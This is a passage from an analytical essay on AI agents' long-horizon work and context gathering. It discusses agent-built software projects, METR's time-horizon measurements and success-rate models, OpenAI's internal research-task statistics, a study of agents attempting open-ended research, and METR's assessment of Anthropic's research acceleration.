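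| Known faults | Garbled tab title, badly styled buttons | No 16-bit compiler for x86 processors | 19 regressions, since fixed |

Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026) gives the figures for how long the compiler took to build. Conffab's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026) reposts Willison's account of the faults he found when he tried the browser. Line counts are a poor way to compare software, since a shorter program that does the same job is usually better. The browser project used at least a dozen times as many tokens as the Bun port, and the browser was far less polished.

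Neither project shows that agents can maintain software for long. According to Lockwood, by late July nobody had changed the browser's or the compiler's code for months. Both were experiments, so their makers may never have planned to maintain them. But maintainers learn much of what they know from users who report faults, ask for features and depend on old quirks, and neither program ever had many users.

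Cursor also reports that agents spent more than three weeks replacing the framework behind its own product's interface, adding 266,000 lines and removing 193,000. This is the longest of these runs and, like the Bun port, it converted an existing program.

### Where the context was

A project can last two weeks without any single agent working that long. Carlini's 16 agents used nearly 2,000 sessions, or about 125 each. Even if the agents never paused, the average session lasted less than three hours. The shared code and its history persisted for the full two weeks, and each new session could read them.

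The supports around these projects took over most of the six steps in gathering context. In the Bun port, a failing test made a gap easy to notice. To find out what a function should do, an agent could read the Zig original, where the answer was always available. Nobody had to judge which facts might matter later, because the whole old program stayed on disk and commits recorded the new work. To recall something, an agent could open the file named in the error message. If an agent believed something false about the code, a test was likely to fail and expose the mistake.

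Nearly everything that mattered was on disk, so agents could recover lost progress from there, as in Salle and colleagues' tests. Cursor similarly reports in its post that new agents could still understand its browser's code and make progress, even though it ran to a million lines.

The compiler and the browser had less to copy, but they had targets that other people had spent decades defining. The compiler could be tested by checking whether C programs compiled and ran correctly, and Linux had millions of lines of C to try. Willison had predicted that a browser built mostly with AI would appear by 2029, and he called the existing tests of web standards the "cheat code". An online summary of Carlini's project, *Building a C Compiler with a Team of Parallel Claudes*, concludes that his method works only if the automatic checks are nearly perfect.

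Gergely similarly thinks that repeating the Bun port would take an extremely robust test suite, a large budget and a motivated engineer who knows the code very well. He quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who considers $165,000 an incredible deal but says Fable is best at hard, focused tasks "with clear reward functions".

Cursor's browser suggests that obvious errors can survive where the checks are weaker. Willison found that it displayed Google's home page mostly correctly, but with a huge plus icon next to the search button, which anyone who has used Google would notice. The error may have remained because no test covered it, or because the agents hadn't got to it yet.

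Without these supports, an agent has to supply the missing steps itself, and agents did this badly in the simulated companies and in Andon Labs' shop. An agent can't run a command that lists everything wrong with a plan to close the centrifuge line. If the plan is a mistake, the first sign may come a year later, when the hospital buyer moves his analyser contract, and even then nobody may connect the lost contract to the closure.

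Software has decisions like that too. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, reports that Chris Lattner, who created the Swift programming language and has built several compilers, reviewed the code of Carlini's compiler and was generally impressed. Lattner expects rewriting and translation to become work for AI, which he thinks makes design and stewardship more important. An agent could learn from Bun's code how the program worked, but not that its owner lay awake worrying about crashes or that his users would not accept a year without new features. Those were the reasons to do the port and to do it quickly.

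### Developers who knew their code

Most programming isn't a port, and much of the context is in the programmer's head. In early 2025, METR tested AI in that situation with 16 experienced open-source developers, who supplied 246 tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. They had expected it to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20 percent.

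The likely reasons METR gave include the developers' familiarity with the code and their projects' unwritten standards. The AI was new to the projects, so explaining a task to it and checking its answer could easily take a developer longer than doing the work.

The trial measured how much AI helped developers, not what agents could do by themselves. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now several generations old, so the results are best read as describing the AI tools of that time.

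METR started a larger follow-up in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers who had taken part in the first trial now took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4 percent less. Both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect, but METR thought they probably understated the benefit.

Developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join METR's trial because it would have banned AI for half their tasks. Others joined but held back the tasks they least wanted to do without AI, which were probably the ones where it would have saved the most time. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Randomly allowing or banning AI on each task therefore no longer gave a reliable comparison, so METR decided to change the design.

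## METR's week-long tasks and its tests of judgment

METR also had to redesign its time horizons, because the best models could do nearly every task in the original set. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published results for publicly available models on an extended set, with much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. A person can learn a good deal about a project in a week, so this is the first time horizon long enough to bear on gathering context, though how much it shows depends on what the tasks involve.

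### Why the older tasks ran out

To find where its fitted curve crosses 50 percent, METR needs tasks that a model usually completes and longer ones that it usually fails. By 2026 it had few of the longer kind. The suite in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest.

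Suppose the longest tasks take people 16 hours and a new model completes 80 percent of them. Its horizon must be longer than 16 hours, but how much longer depends on how steeply success falls beyond that point. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the relation between the two horizons. If *h* is the 50 percent horizon and *β* the steepness of the curve, then

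80% horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*).

With an 80 percent horizon of 16 hours, *h* is 32 hours if *β* is 2, 64 hours if *β* is 1, and 256 hours if *β* is 0.5. METR would need longer tasks to tell which is right, so it regarded any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable.

The uncertainty was already large below that limit. According to Lee, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. He quotes METR's David Rein as saying that "extremely noisy" was meant literally. Changing the tasks could also change a result substantially. When METR revised its suite and the software that ran it, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 percent, from 138 minutes to 214, and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent, although the models themselves had not changed.

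Adding longer tasks, the obvious remedy, would take a lot of human work. Three human attempts at each of 30 week-long tasks would take 3,600 hours, more than the 2,529 hours people spent on all the attempts in METR's original study. Many of those attempts would probably fail, since people often completed fewer than half of the long tasks they tried. According to a comment on *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a post on the forum LessWrong, most work that takes people more than 16 hours is not fully self-contained. Longer self-contained tasks would therefore be less typical of jobs of the same length.

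### About a working week

The new tasks are much longer than the old ones, but their lengths are at least partly estimates, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. A 40-hour estimate depends on who the estimator imagines doing the task. METR's convention is a skilled newcomer, but an estimator who knows the kind of project well may picture someone who already knows the code. The estimate would then be too short for a newcomer, which would make the models' horizons look shorter too.

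Faisal gives the new doubling time as roughly 3.6 months. Newsroom America says the original chart showed a doubling every four months, but the original figure was about seven months, and the faster rates came later.

| Measurement | Time to double |
|---|---|
| Original tasks, 2019 to 2025 | about 7 months |
| Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2023 | 131 days |
| Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2024 | 89 days |
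| November 2026 update, as reported by Faisal | about 110 days |

The two reported numbers are reasonably consistent. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 5.3 hours. If Astra reached 40 hours in September 2026, the horizon doubled 2.9 times in just over nine months, or once every 3.2 months. Measured from Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of 12 hours, it would have doubled every four months. This is only a rough check, because it compares results from different sets of tasks and Opus 4.6's true horizon could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours.

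The press accounts give a single figure with no confidence interval, so "about a week" sounds more exact than it probably is. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis, found that an error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the 40-hour figure had an error of that size, the true value could be as low as 17 hours or as high as 92. Counting people's failed attempts as well as their successful ones raised horizons by 28 to 47 percent, which would turn 40 hours into 51 to 59.

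The doubling time was much more stable, changing by less than 10 percent in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. This makes sense because using people who are twice as slow on every task would double every model's horizon without changing the growth rate. But an error that grows with task length would change the growth rate. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks would look too short and METR would underestimate how fast models are improving. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

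If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow from 40 hours to 167, which METR counts as a working month, in a little over seven months, and to 1,040 hours, or 26 working weeks, in about 17 months. Counting from Astra's release, they would reach those lengths in the spring of 2027 and early 2028. METR's original trend pointed to 2030 for the working month. The head of the centrifuge division has been in her job for 26 weeks. It is far from certain that an agent with a 26-week horizon could do what she did in that time, though the equal durations might make it appear to match her.

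### Tasks without quick feedback

A programmer can usually find out within minutes whether a program runs. METR also wanted to test work where nobody finds out so quickly, because much of AI research is like that. (How far AI speeds up such research at one company is the subject of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).)

In one judgment task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models graded philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, and that the models graded the arguments worse than people did. It gives no scores for either task.

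Yet the same article says that METR now rates Claude Opus 5.5 and other new models "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models were "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Faisal is harsher, saying that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work.

Newsroom America's two statements are compatible if "above the bar" and "useful" mean different things. A design could be good enough to pass as a junior researcher's work and still not be useful to METR, perhaps because METR already has something similar or could not afford to run it. On that reading, models improved noticeably within a year but had not produced an evaluation that METR wanted. Faisal's account would then be too harsh on Opus 5.5, although "borderline" is not a clear pass.

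The two tasks probably test different things. Someone designing an evaluation for METR needs to know which ones METR already runs, which of its results the staff distrust and what they worry about missing. Much of this comes up in conversation and may never be written down. A clever researcher from another field might also propose nothing useful in the first week. So the failure could come from poor judgment, missing context or both. The press accounts include no comparison with human newcomers that would help to tell these causes apart.

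Grading a philosophical argument needs far less context, because the argument is on the page. The models' weakness at this task looks more like poor judgment than a lack of context, similar to Luna's response to the 91-minute late opening. But philosophers disagree about what makes an argument good. If METR used the opinions of human experts as its standard, human graders may have had an advantage because they were trained in the same tradition as those experts.

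Models are better at programming than at such tasks partly because of how developers train them. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, but is much harder to apply when success is vaguely defined or takes a long time to appear.

Developers can train models on any task that a computer can grade, as METR's January note points out. So to avoid overstating what models can do in real work, METR would have to build gradable tasks that are more realistic than the ones AI companies use for training, which is difficult. Naam makes a related objection, that mechanical grading favours tidy tasks over messy ones. Having METR's own staff grade tasks avoids some of these problems, but it takes many hours of expert time, and the scores depend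 on who does the grading.

Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models did worse on them. He thinks a fuller understanding will take much more work. A change from "clearly below" to "borderline above" is encouraging, but two grades are not enough to calculate a doubling time.

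Executives also often decide without quick feedback, so an agent in their position would need both context and the judgment to use it. The new results suggest that agents' judgment is improving but still unreliable.

### What an agent learns during a week-long task

A 40-hour horizon is some evidence that agents can gather context. Finishing a week-long programming project requires learning things about it, such as which parts of the code are fragile and which repairs have already failed. An agent that completes half of such projects must find out much of this and use it later, through its context window, its notes or the files it changes. This supports Amodei's view that models can learn a good deal without changing their weights.

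An agent may finish a task that takes a person 40 hours within a day, so it doesn't need to remember anything for a week. A company's staff, suppliers and customers are unlikely to change much in that time, and a correct note from the first hour is usually still correct in the last. Of the six steps in gathering context, such a task tests noticing, recording and recall, but it hardly tests whether an agent can correct a note that is no longer true.

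The new suite may not test whether an agent can ask people for information either. All the tasks in the older suite were self-contained, and none involved a conversation with a person. Witkin quotes the original paper's list of ways its tasks differ from real work, including that they involve no interaction with other agents and that few require careful use of a scarce resource. The new tasks are longer and some are more open-ended, but neither Faisal nor Newsroom America describes one in which an agent has to consult anyone.

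METR's method makes it awkward to include tasks that require help from a colleague, because a fair comparison would need that colleague to be equally helpful to every human and every agent over a whole week. Trainee-Bench solved this by using language models as colleagues, but they were more forthcoming than human colleagues.

In its January note, METR asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that a model could do a three-year project with the feedback a manager normally gives an employee, or completely alone. METR says there is no right answer, because no task in the suite at the time involved an exchange with a human. The difference already matters for a week's work. A new employee who misunderstands an assignment on Monday will probably be corrected by Tuesday, but an agent working alone could waste the whole week.

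Because METR times newcomers, a 40-hour task on its scale could take an insider anywhere from about 2 to nearly 39 hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is consistent with a large gap between newcomers and insiders. It reports that in October agents completed an estimated 46 percent of the company's own research tasks that take two to four hours, at most a tenth of a 40-hour week. Missing context is one possible reason, but OpenAI's tasks also differ from METR's in subject, tidiness and how people judge the result.

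A week-long horizon in software is also weak evidence about other skills. When METR applied its method to visual computer use, where a model must read and click on a screen, the horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. At the same ratio, a model with a 40-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of 24 to 60 minutes in visual computer use. The ratio comes from older models and may have shrunk since. Still, an agent that manages a company has to use whatever software the company has, so its weakest necessary skill could limit how much context it gathers.

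### From one week to four

Suppose an agent has a horizon of 40 hours and gets a job that would take a person four weeks. Toby Ord, a philosopher who has analysed METR's data, proposed a simple way to estimate its chances in 2025. He assumed that an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour of the task, however far it has got. Its chance of success then falls as radioactive material decays, with a constant half-life. If *T* is the half-life and *d* the length of the task, then

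P(success) = (1/2)^(*d*/*T*).

The half-life is the same as the 50 percent time horizon. With a half-life of 40 hours, *d*/*T* for a 160-hour job is 160/40, or 4, so the chance of success is (1/2)⁴, or about 6 percent. The agent has to get through four 40-hour weeks in a row, with a 50 percent chance of failing in each. Its risk of failure in any given hour is only about 1.7 percent, so it can look dependable from hour to hour and still be very likely to fail over several weeks.

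METR's fitted curve falls more slowly. Its formula can be rewritten as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*d*/*h*)^*β*).

For a job four times as long as the agent's 50 percent horizon, this chance of success is 1/(1 + 4^*β*), or 20 percent if *β* is 1. With the same *β*, an agent whose 50 percent horizon is 40 hours would have an 80 percent horizon a quarter as long, or 10 hours. The table compares the two models for an agent with that 40-hour horizon.

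| Length of the job for a person | Ord's model | METR's curve with *β* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 71% | 67% |
| 40 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 80 hours | 25% | 33% |
| 160 hours | 6% | 20% |
| 320 hours | 0.4% | 11% |
| 1,040 hours (26 weeks) | about 1 in 67 million | 3.7% |

The models' predictions are nearly the same for tasks shorter than the horizon but very different for longer ones, so results on short tasks can't show which model is right. METR has always had few long tasks. The choice of model matters for an executive's job because an agent that succeeds at 26 weeks of work one time in 27 might become useful after moderate improvement, while one that succeeds one time in 67 million is hopeless unless its half-life becomes much longer.

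Neither formula has much theory behind it. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, another LessWrong post, finds no strong reason for success to follow METR's type of curve. It cites Alexander Barry's analysis, which found that this curve predicted held-back results at least as well as the alternatives, but that other reasonable curves gave substantially different horizons. Both formulas also assume that longer tasks are harder, which is usually true in METR's data. But on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. METR described this as unexplained in its January note, since the price should roughly reflect the hours of work.

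Success could fall more slowly than Ord's formula predicts because agents are better at some kinds of work than others. An agent that completes 90 percent of week-long jobs of one kind and 10 percent of another, with equal numbers of each, averages 50 percent, so its horizon is a week. If Ord's model holds for each kind separately, the agent's success over four weeks is 0.9^4, or 66 percent, on the first kind and close to zero on the second. The average is then 33 percent, rather than the 6 percent that the formula predicts from the overall average. GPT-5's uneven results on tasks of similar length looked somewhat like this. An employer who knew which kinds of jobs an agent was good at could trust it with much longer jobs of those kinds than its horizon suggests.

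Learning during the job could also slow the fall. Ord noticed that people's success declines more slowly than agents' as tasks get longer. This is probably because people correct their mistakes and learn how the task works. If the risk in the example halved every week because the worker was learning the job, the chances of getting through each of the four weeks would be 50, 71, 84 and 92 percent, and the chance of finishing would be 27 percent. If the risk instead doubled every week, perhaps because summaries kept leaving out instructions and nobody noticed, the chance of finishing would be about 1 in 33,000. Over a month, an agent's ability to gather and keep context might therefore matter more than how well it works in the first week.

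METR's human results are not ideal evidence for this explanation, because its pay scheme encouraged people to give up early. People who are good at long tasks may also be more willing to attempt them. People plausibly make fewer mistakes as they learn a job, but we can't tell from METR's data how much of the difference comes from learning.

An agent with a 40-hour horizon would still be too unreliable for some work within that horizon. In its January note, METR says that some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98 percent of the time, especially when errors have serious consequences and are hard to detect. For an agent with a 40-hour horizon, Ord's model predicts 98 percent success only on tasks of up to about 70 minutes, and METR's curve with *β* = 1 gives about 49 minutes. These numbers are very uncertain, because measuring such high success rates takes far more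 tasks than METR has. METR estimates that measuring a 99 percent horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of lengths, almost all of them free of errors.

Splitting a long job into parts helps if each part can be checked. In Ord's model, an agent would need 16 attempts on average to complete the whole 160-hour job in one go. If every failed attempt ran to the end, that would be work that takes a human 2,560 hours. If the job were split into four 40-hour parts with a reliable check after each, the agent would need two attempts per part on average. The total would then be 320 hours, an eighth as much. In the Bun port, the compiler and the tests did most of this checking.

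This calculation assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, which is too optimistic when an agent keeps failing for the same reason. It also assumes that someone can tell whether a part has succeeded. After a week of preparing to close the centrifuge line, an agent might have a complete, correct cost analysis and a correct timetable but never have asked why the hospital group buys its analysers from the company. Checking those documents would not reveal the omission.

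## Open-ended research inside AI laboratories

Researchers at AI companies routinely give agents real work, and some of these companies now publish how often the agents finish it. Much of that work depends on context. Someone who has spent a year in a laboratory knows which ideas her colleagues tried and why they dropped them, which old results nobody trusts, and what her team lead would consider a waste of computing time. Research is also open-ended, in that a task has no fixed specification and no program can quickly check the result. That makes it more like an executive's work than porting Bun was.

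### OpenAI's own tasks

OpenAI published its first figures in September 2026 and an update in November. It sorts the tasks that researchers give to coding agents by an estimate of how long each would take a person. A classifier, itself an AI agent, then looks for evidence of how each task turned out, and OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain. This probably removes many of the most open-ended tasks, since it can take months to learn whether an idea for an experiment was good.

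OpenAI reports that between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 percent for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13 to 35 percent for four-to-eight-hour tasks. The company warns that part of the gain may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The rate would rise as researchers learned what agents do well, but fall as they delegated more ambitious tasks.

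In the six months before the September post, a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If those tasks would otherwise have failed, people's help more than doubled the number that succeeded. OpenAI doesn't say how many interventions supplied a missing fact and how many corrected a bad decision, so it's unclear how often missing context was the problem.

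Success also varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 percent of those that involved launching one, and 25 percent of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve finished models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the November update, adds success rates of 72 percent for answering technical questions and 29 percent for building training environments. Missing context may explain the gap between monitoring and launching, because an agent monitoring a run has the relevant numbers in front of it, while launching one requires knowing its purpose and which settings went wrong last time. Differences in task length or difficulty could also explain the gap.

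Agents have picked up some local knowledge. OpenAI's staff say agents are very good at troubleshooting the company's internal research systems, which a model presumably learned little about in training. Several teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them. This supports Albanie's idea of a context overhang, since agents can evidently use a company's code and documents once they have access to them.

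High-level planning still makes up a minimal fraction of the text that OpenAI's agents produce. Infobae reports that researchers credited people with all the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers in pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One said the main idea was his own but began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Others complained that agents lack "research taste" and produce slop that needs close review.

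### Sixteen minutes or forty hours

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam calculates that agents reach 80 percent success on real-work tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The 80 percent horizons he derives from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long, roughly nine and six hours. He also finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. Google's chart, released with its Gemini Argon model, covers only one period, so it can't show growth. Naam thinks forecasters should stop relying on benchmark horizons now that figures like these exist.

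OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check. In METR's curve, (*d*/*h*)^*β* equals the odds of failure, (1 − P)/P. If the typical task in each range is at the geometric midpoint, the October odds of failure are 0.54/0.46, or 1.17, at 2.8 hours and 0.65/0.35, or 1.86, at 5.7 hours. Doubling a task's length therefore multiplies these odds by 1.58, so *β* is about 0.66. The same calculation for March gives a *β* of about 1.

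| Implied horizon | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| 80 percent | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The October figure for 80 percent matches Naam's closely, but partly by luck. Two rates for tasks of several hours are a poor guide to tasks of a quarter of an hour, and Naam's figure includes an adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. His conclusion about growth also depends heavily on the threshold. In the table, the 80 percent horizon barely moved, while the 50 percent horizon doubled about every five months, somewhat slower than the 3.6 months in METR's latest update.

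An 80 percent threshold is very sensitive to impossible requests. If one request in ten is impossible, an agent needs 89 percent success on the others to reach 80 percent overall. On METR's curve with a *β* of 1, its measured horizon would then be half as long as it would be without the impossible requests. Naam adjusts for this and still finds a large gap, so impossible requests can't explain all of it.

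A better reply is that METR counts the hours a newcomer would need, whereas an estimate for a task at OpenAI may well assume someone who already works there. At 50 percent success, METR's 40 hours is about 18 times OpenAI's 2.2. The biggest slowdown for newcomers in METR's repository experiment was just as large, so unfamiliarity could just about explain the whole gap, though probably not on tasks this long. Naam mentions a similar allowance of up to tenfold and notes that the gaps he finds are larger.

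The rest is probably due to missing context and messy real-world requests, both of which are rare in METR's tasks. Naam is therefore right that a 40-hour benchmark horizon doesn't mean an agent can do a week of research at OpenAI unattended. His argument that agents' ability to do real work is growing slowly is weaker, since success on the longest tasks nearly tripled in seven months. Which threshold matters also depends on how people use the agent. A researcher who checks every result can gain a lot from an agent that succeeds half the time, but an executive who wants to delegate a decision without checking it needs a more reliable agent.

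### Two questions from unpublished papers

Most of the tasks in OpenAI's figures take hours, and a researcher has already decided that each one is worth doing. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents a whole project. They asked two research teams, each with a paper that nobody outside the team had seen, to write down the paper's central question without hinting at promising approaches. An agent then tried to answer each question and write its own paper. The teams graded the results as they would submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

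One question was how the "personas" a language model can adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the tables of data fed to a model no longer resemble the data it was built for. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had five days, which the team extended to six, along with $3,000 of model use, rented graphics processors and internet access.

The agents did the engineering almost entirely alone, though people had to repair one bug in the harness. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, worked out why four rented machines kept crashing and produced finished documents. This went much better than expected, as nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand thought the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

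The research itself was poor. The papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The agent working on tables tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap". The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

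| What an agent did | What it had to go on | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped its best ideas after tests on small or artificial datasets | AI reviewers that criticised the data | Poor judgment |
| Stopped exploring after 5 of 42 planned hours | Its own plan and explicit instructions | Poor judgment, perhaps with lost context |
| Left more than half of its model budget unspent | A live record of money and time | Poor judgment |
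| Exceeded the nine-page limit | The limit in its instructions | Lost context or carelessness |
| Relied on the most lenient AI reviewing tool | Harsher verdicts from the other reviewers | Poor judgment, and no experience of the tool |
| Treated fatal flaws like minor ones | Long lists of criticisms | Poor judgment, and missing knowledge of what referees care about |

Judgment appears in nearly every row. The projects needed little knowledge of any particular laboratory, so missing local context can't explain much of the failure. The last row is the hardest to classify. AI reviewers found many of the flaws that the human experts later found, but listed them beside trivial ones, and the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. A researcher who has seen papers rejected for hand-picked data knows which criticism to act on first. People acquire that knowledge in much the same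 way as local context, though it belongs more to a field than to an organisation.

Context about the problem itself also mattered. Both graders noticed that the agents' opening hypotheses resembled their own initial approaches. The human researchers then spent months learning why the obvious ideas fell short and what to try next, a process Byrnes also described in his lidar work. The agents gave up their most ambitious targets within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards.

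The comparison is uneven because the agents had six days and the human researchers had several months, and nobody gave a human newcomer six days with the same question. Many good researchers would also fail to produce a NeurIPS paper in that time. But the agents finished early and left money unspent, so lack of time wasn't their main difficulty. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. That could have lowered the scores by a point or so, but it can't explain why some conclusions didn't follow from the evidence.

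Two questions are a small sample, and the models tested are no longer the newest. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw nearly all the same faults, which makes it less likely that the original harness caused them. They didn't test GPT-6 Astra. The agents did drop more appealing claims when the data didn't support them, and the team found no sign that they had hidden or misrepresented results.

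### Twice as fast at Anthropic

Anthropic's own measure is much more favourable. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development work as of August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervise the work that Claude leads.

Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. They might judge another Claude generously, and they could also overstate its share of the work if they relied on written records. If a researcher spends a morning talking to colleagues about which experiment to run and then types two lines of instructions, the record would show Claude doing nearly everything. It would omit the context that the researcher gathered and Claude never had to.

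METR gave an outside assessment on 5 November, after its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews. They compared models using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, index scores have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made "roughly two years of historical progress over the last year".

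The estimate is less certain than its interval implies. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, while other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

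Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic heavily redacted METR's report, as it had the right to do. METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment far more than METR would like. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check, but says that publishing what drives the speed-up would help others go faster.

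Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, which gave it a reason to appear to be making rapid progress. Yet KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR judged the company's public risk report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration". METR takes no payment from the companies it studies, though it accepts free use of their models.

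Employees' impressions are much less reliable than the benchmark scores. In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used its best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, technical workers gave a median estimate of 1.4 to 2 times for the increase in the value of their work, and METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suspects its staff answered lower because they remembered its earlier findings about how badly people judge their own speed with AI.

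Code output is easier to count, but it exaggerates the effect. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. Under standard economic assumptions, he still concludes that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output, if the code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with him.

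### People who supply the context

Agents can double a laboratory's speed even when they fail at whole research projects. In a report quoted by Zvi, a blogger who follows AI closely, the staff METR interviewed said the acceleration came mainly from AI assistance and much less from agents working independently. With AI assistance, a researcher notices that something is worth investigating, remembers what went wrong months earlier, and gives an agent a job of a few hours. She then reads the result and decides what to do next. The agent needs to do only the parts of the six context-gathering steps that fit inside that job.

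One researcher can support a lot of agent work. Infobae reported that by October each OpenAI researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays every calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. Researchers don't need to know 11 times as much about a project to keep those agents busy, though reviewing the results takes time.

Nobody acted as a supervisor in the shadow evaluations. A supervisor who checked on the personas agent at hour six could have told it to go back to the methods it had skipped. She could also have picked out the one criticism in a long review that would be fatal to the paper. This might not have rescued either project, but a few minutes of advice might have put several days of competent engineering to much better use.

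The same arrangement limits how much faster a laboratory can get. If agents make a share *s* of the work *k* times as fast and leave the rest alone, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

If agents do half the work 12 times as fast, a figure taken from the Anthropic polls, the work as a whole goes 1.85 times as fast. Even infinitely fast agents would raise the overall speedup only to 2. If agents did three-quarters of the work at the same twelvefold speed, it would be 3.2. Beyond a certain point, the work can speed up further only if agents take over what people still do, including choosing what to investigate. In its September post, OpenAI similarly expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks.

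Benchmark scores also can't show whether agents are getting better at that remaining work. METR's conclusion about Anthropic concerns "well-specified tasks", for which someone has already supplied the context. A company could double its rate of progress on such tasks while its models still relied on people to set priorities about as much as they did a year earlier.

Zvi reads the evidence differently, saying that a naive extrapolation puts fully automated AI research less than a year away. He quotes Benjamin Todd's projection from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027. METR saw no clear bottleneck in the next 12 months, but said that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study. The rise from 1 to 26 percent in six months is very fast, but laboratories presumably handed over the work that needed the least context first, so the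 remaining work may be harder to hand over. One OpenAI researcher was sure that people still choose ideas better than agents do, but very uncertain whether this would last.

Delegating work to agents could also change what researchers know. Researchers pick up some of their context by reading logs, fixing broken experiments and hearing about other people's failures at office hours, and agents now do much of that for them. Mintzberg's Mr M., for example, might have approved the medical centre's new wing if he had sent an agent round the plant instead of walking round it himself.
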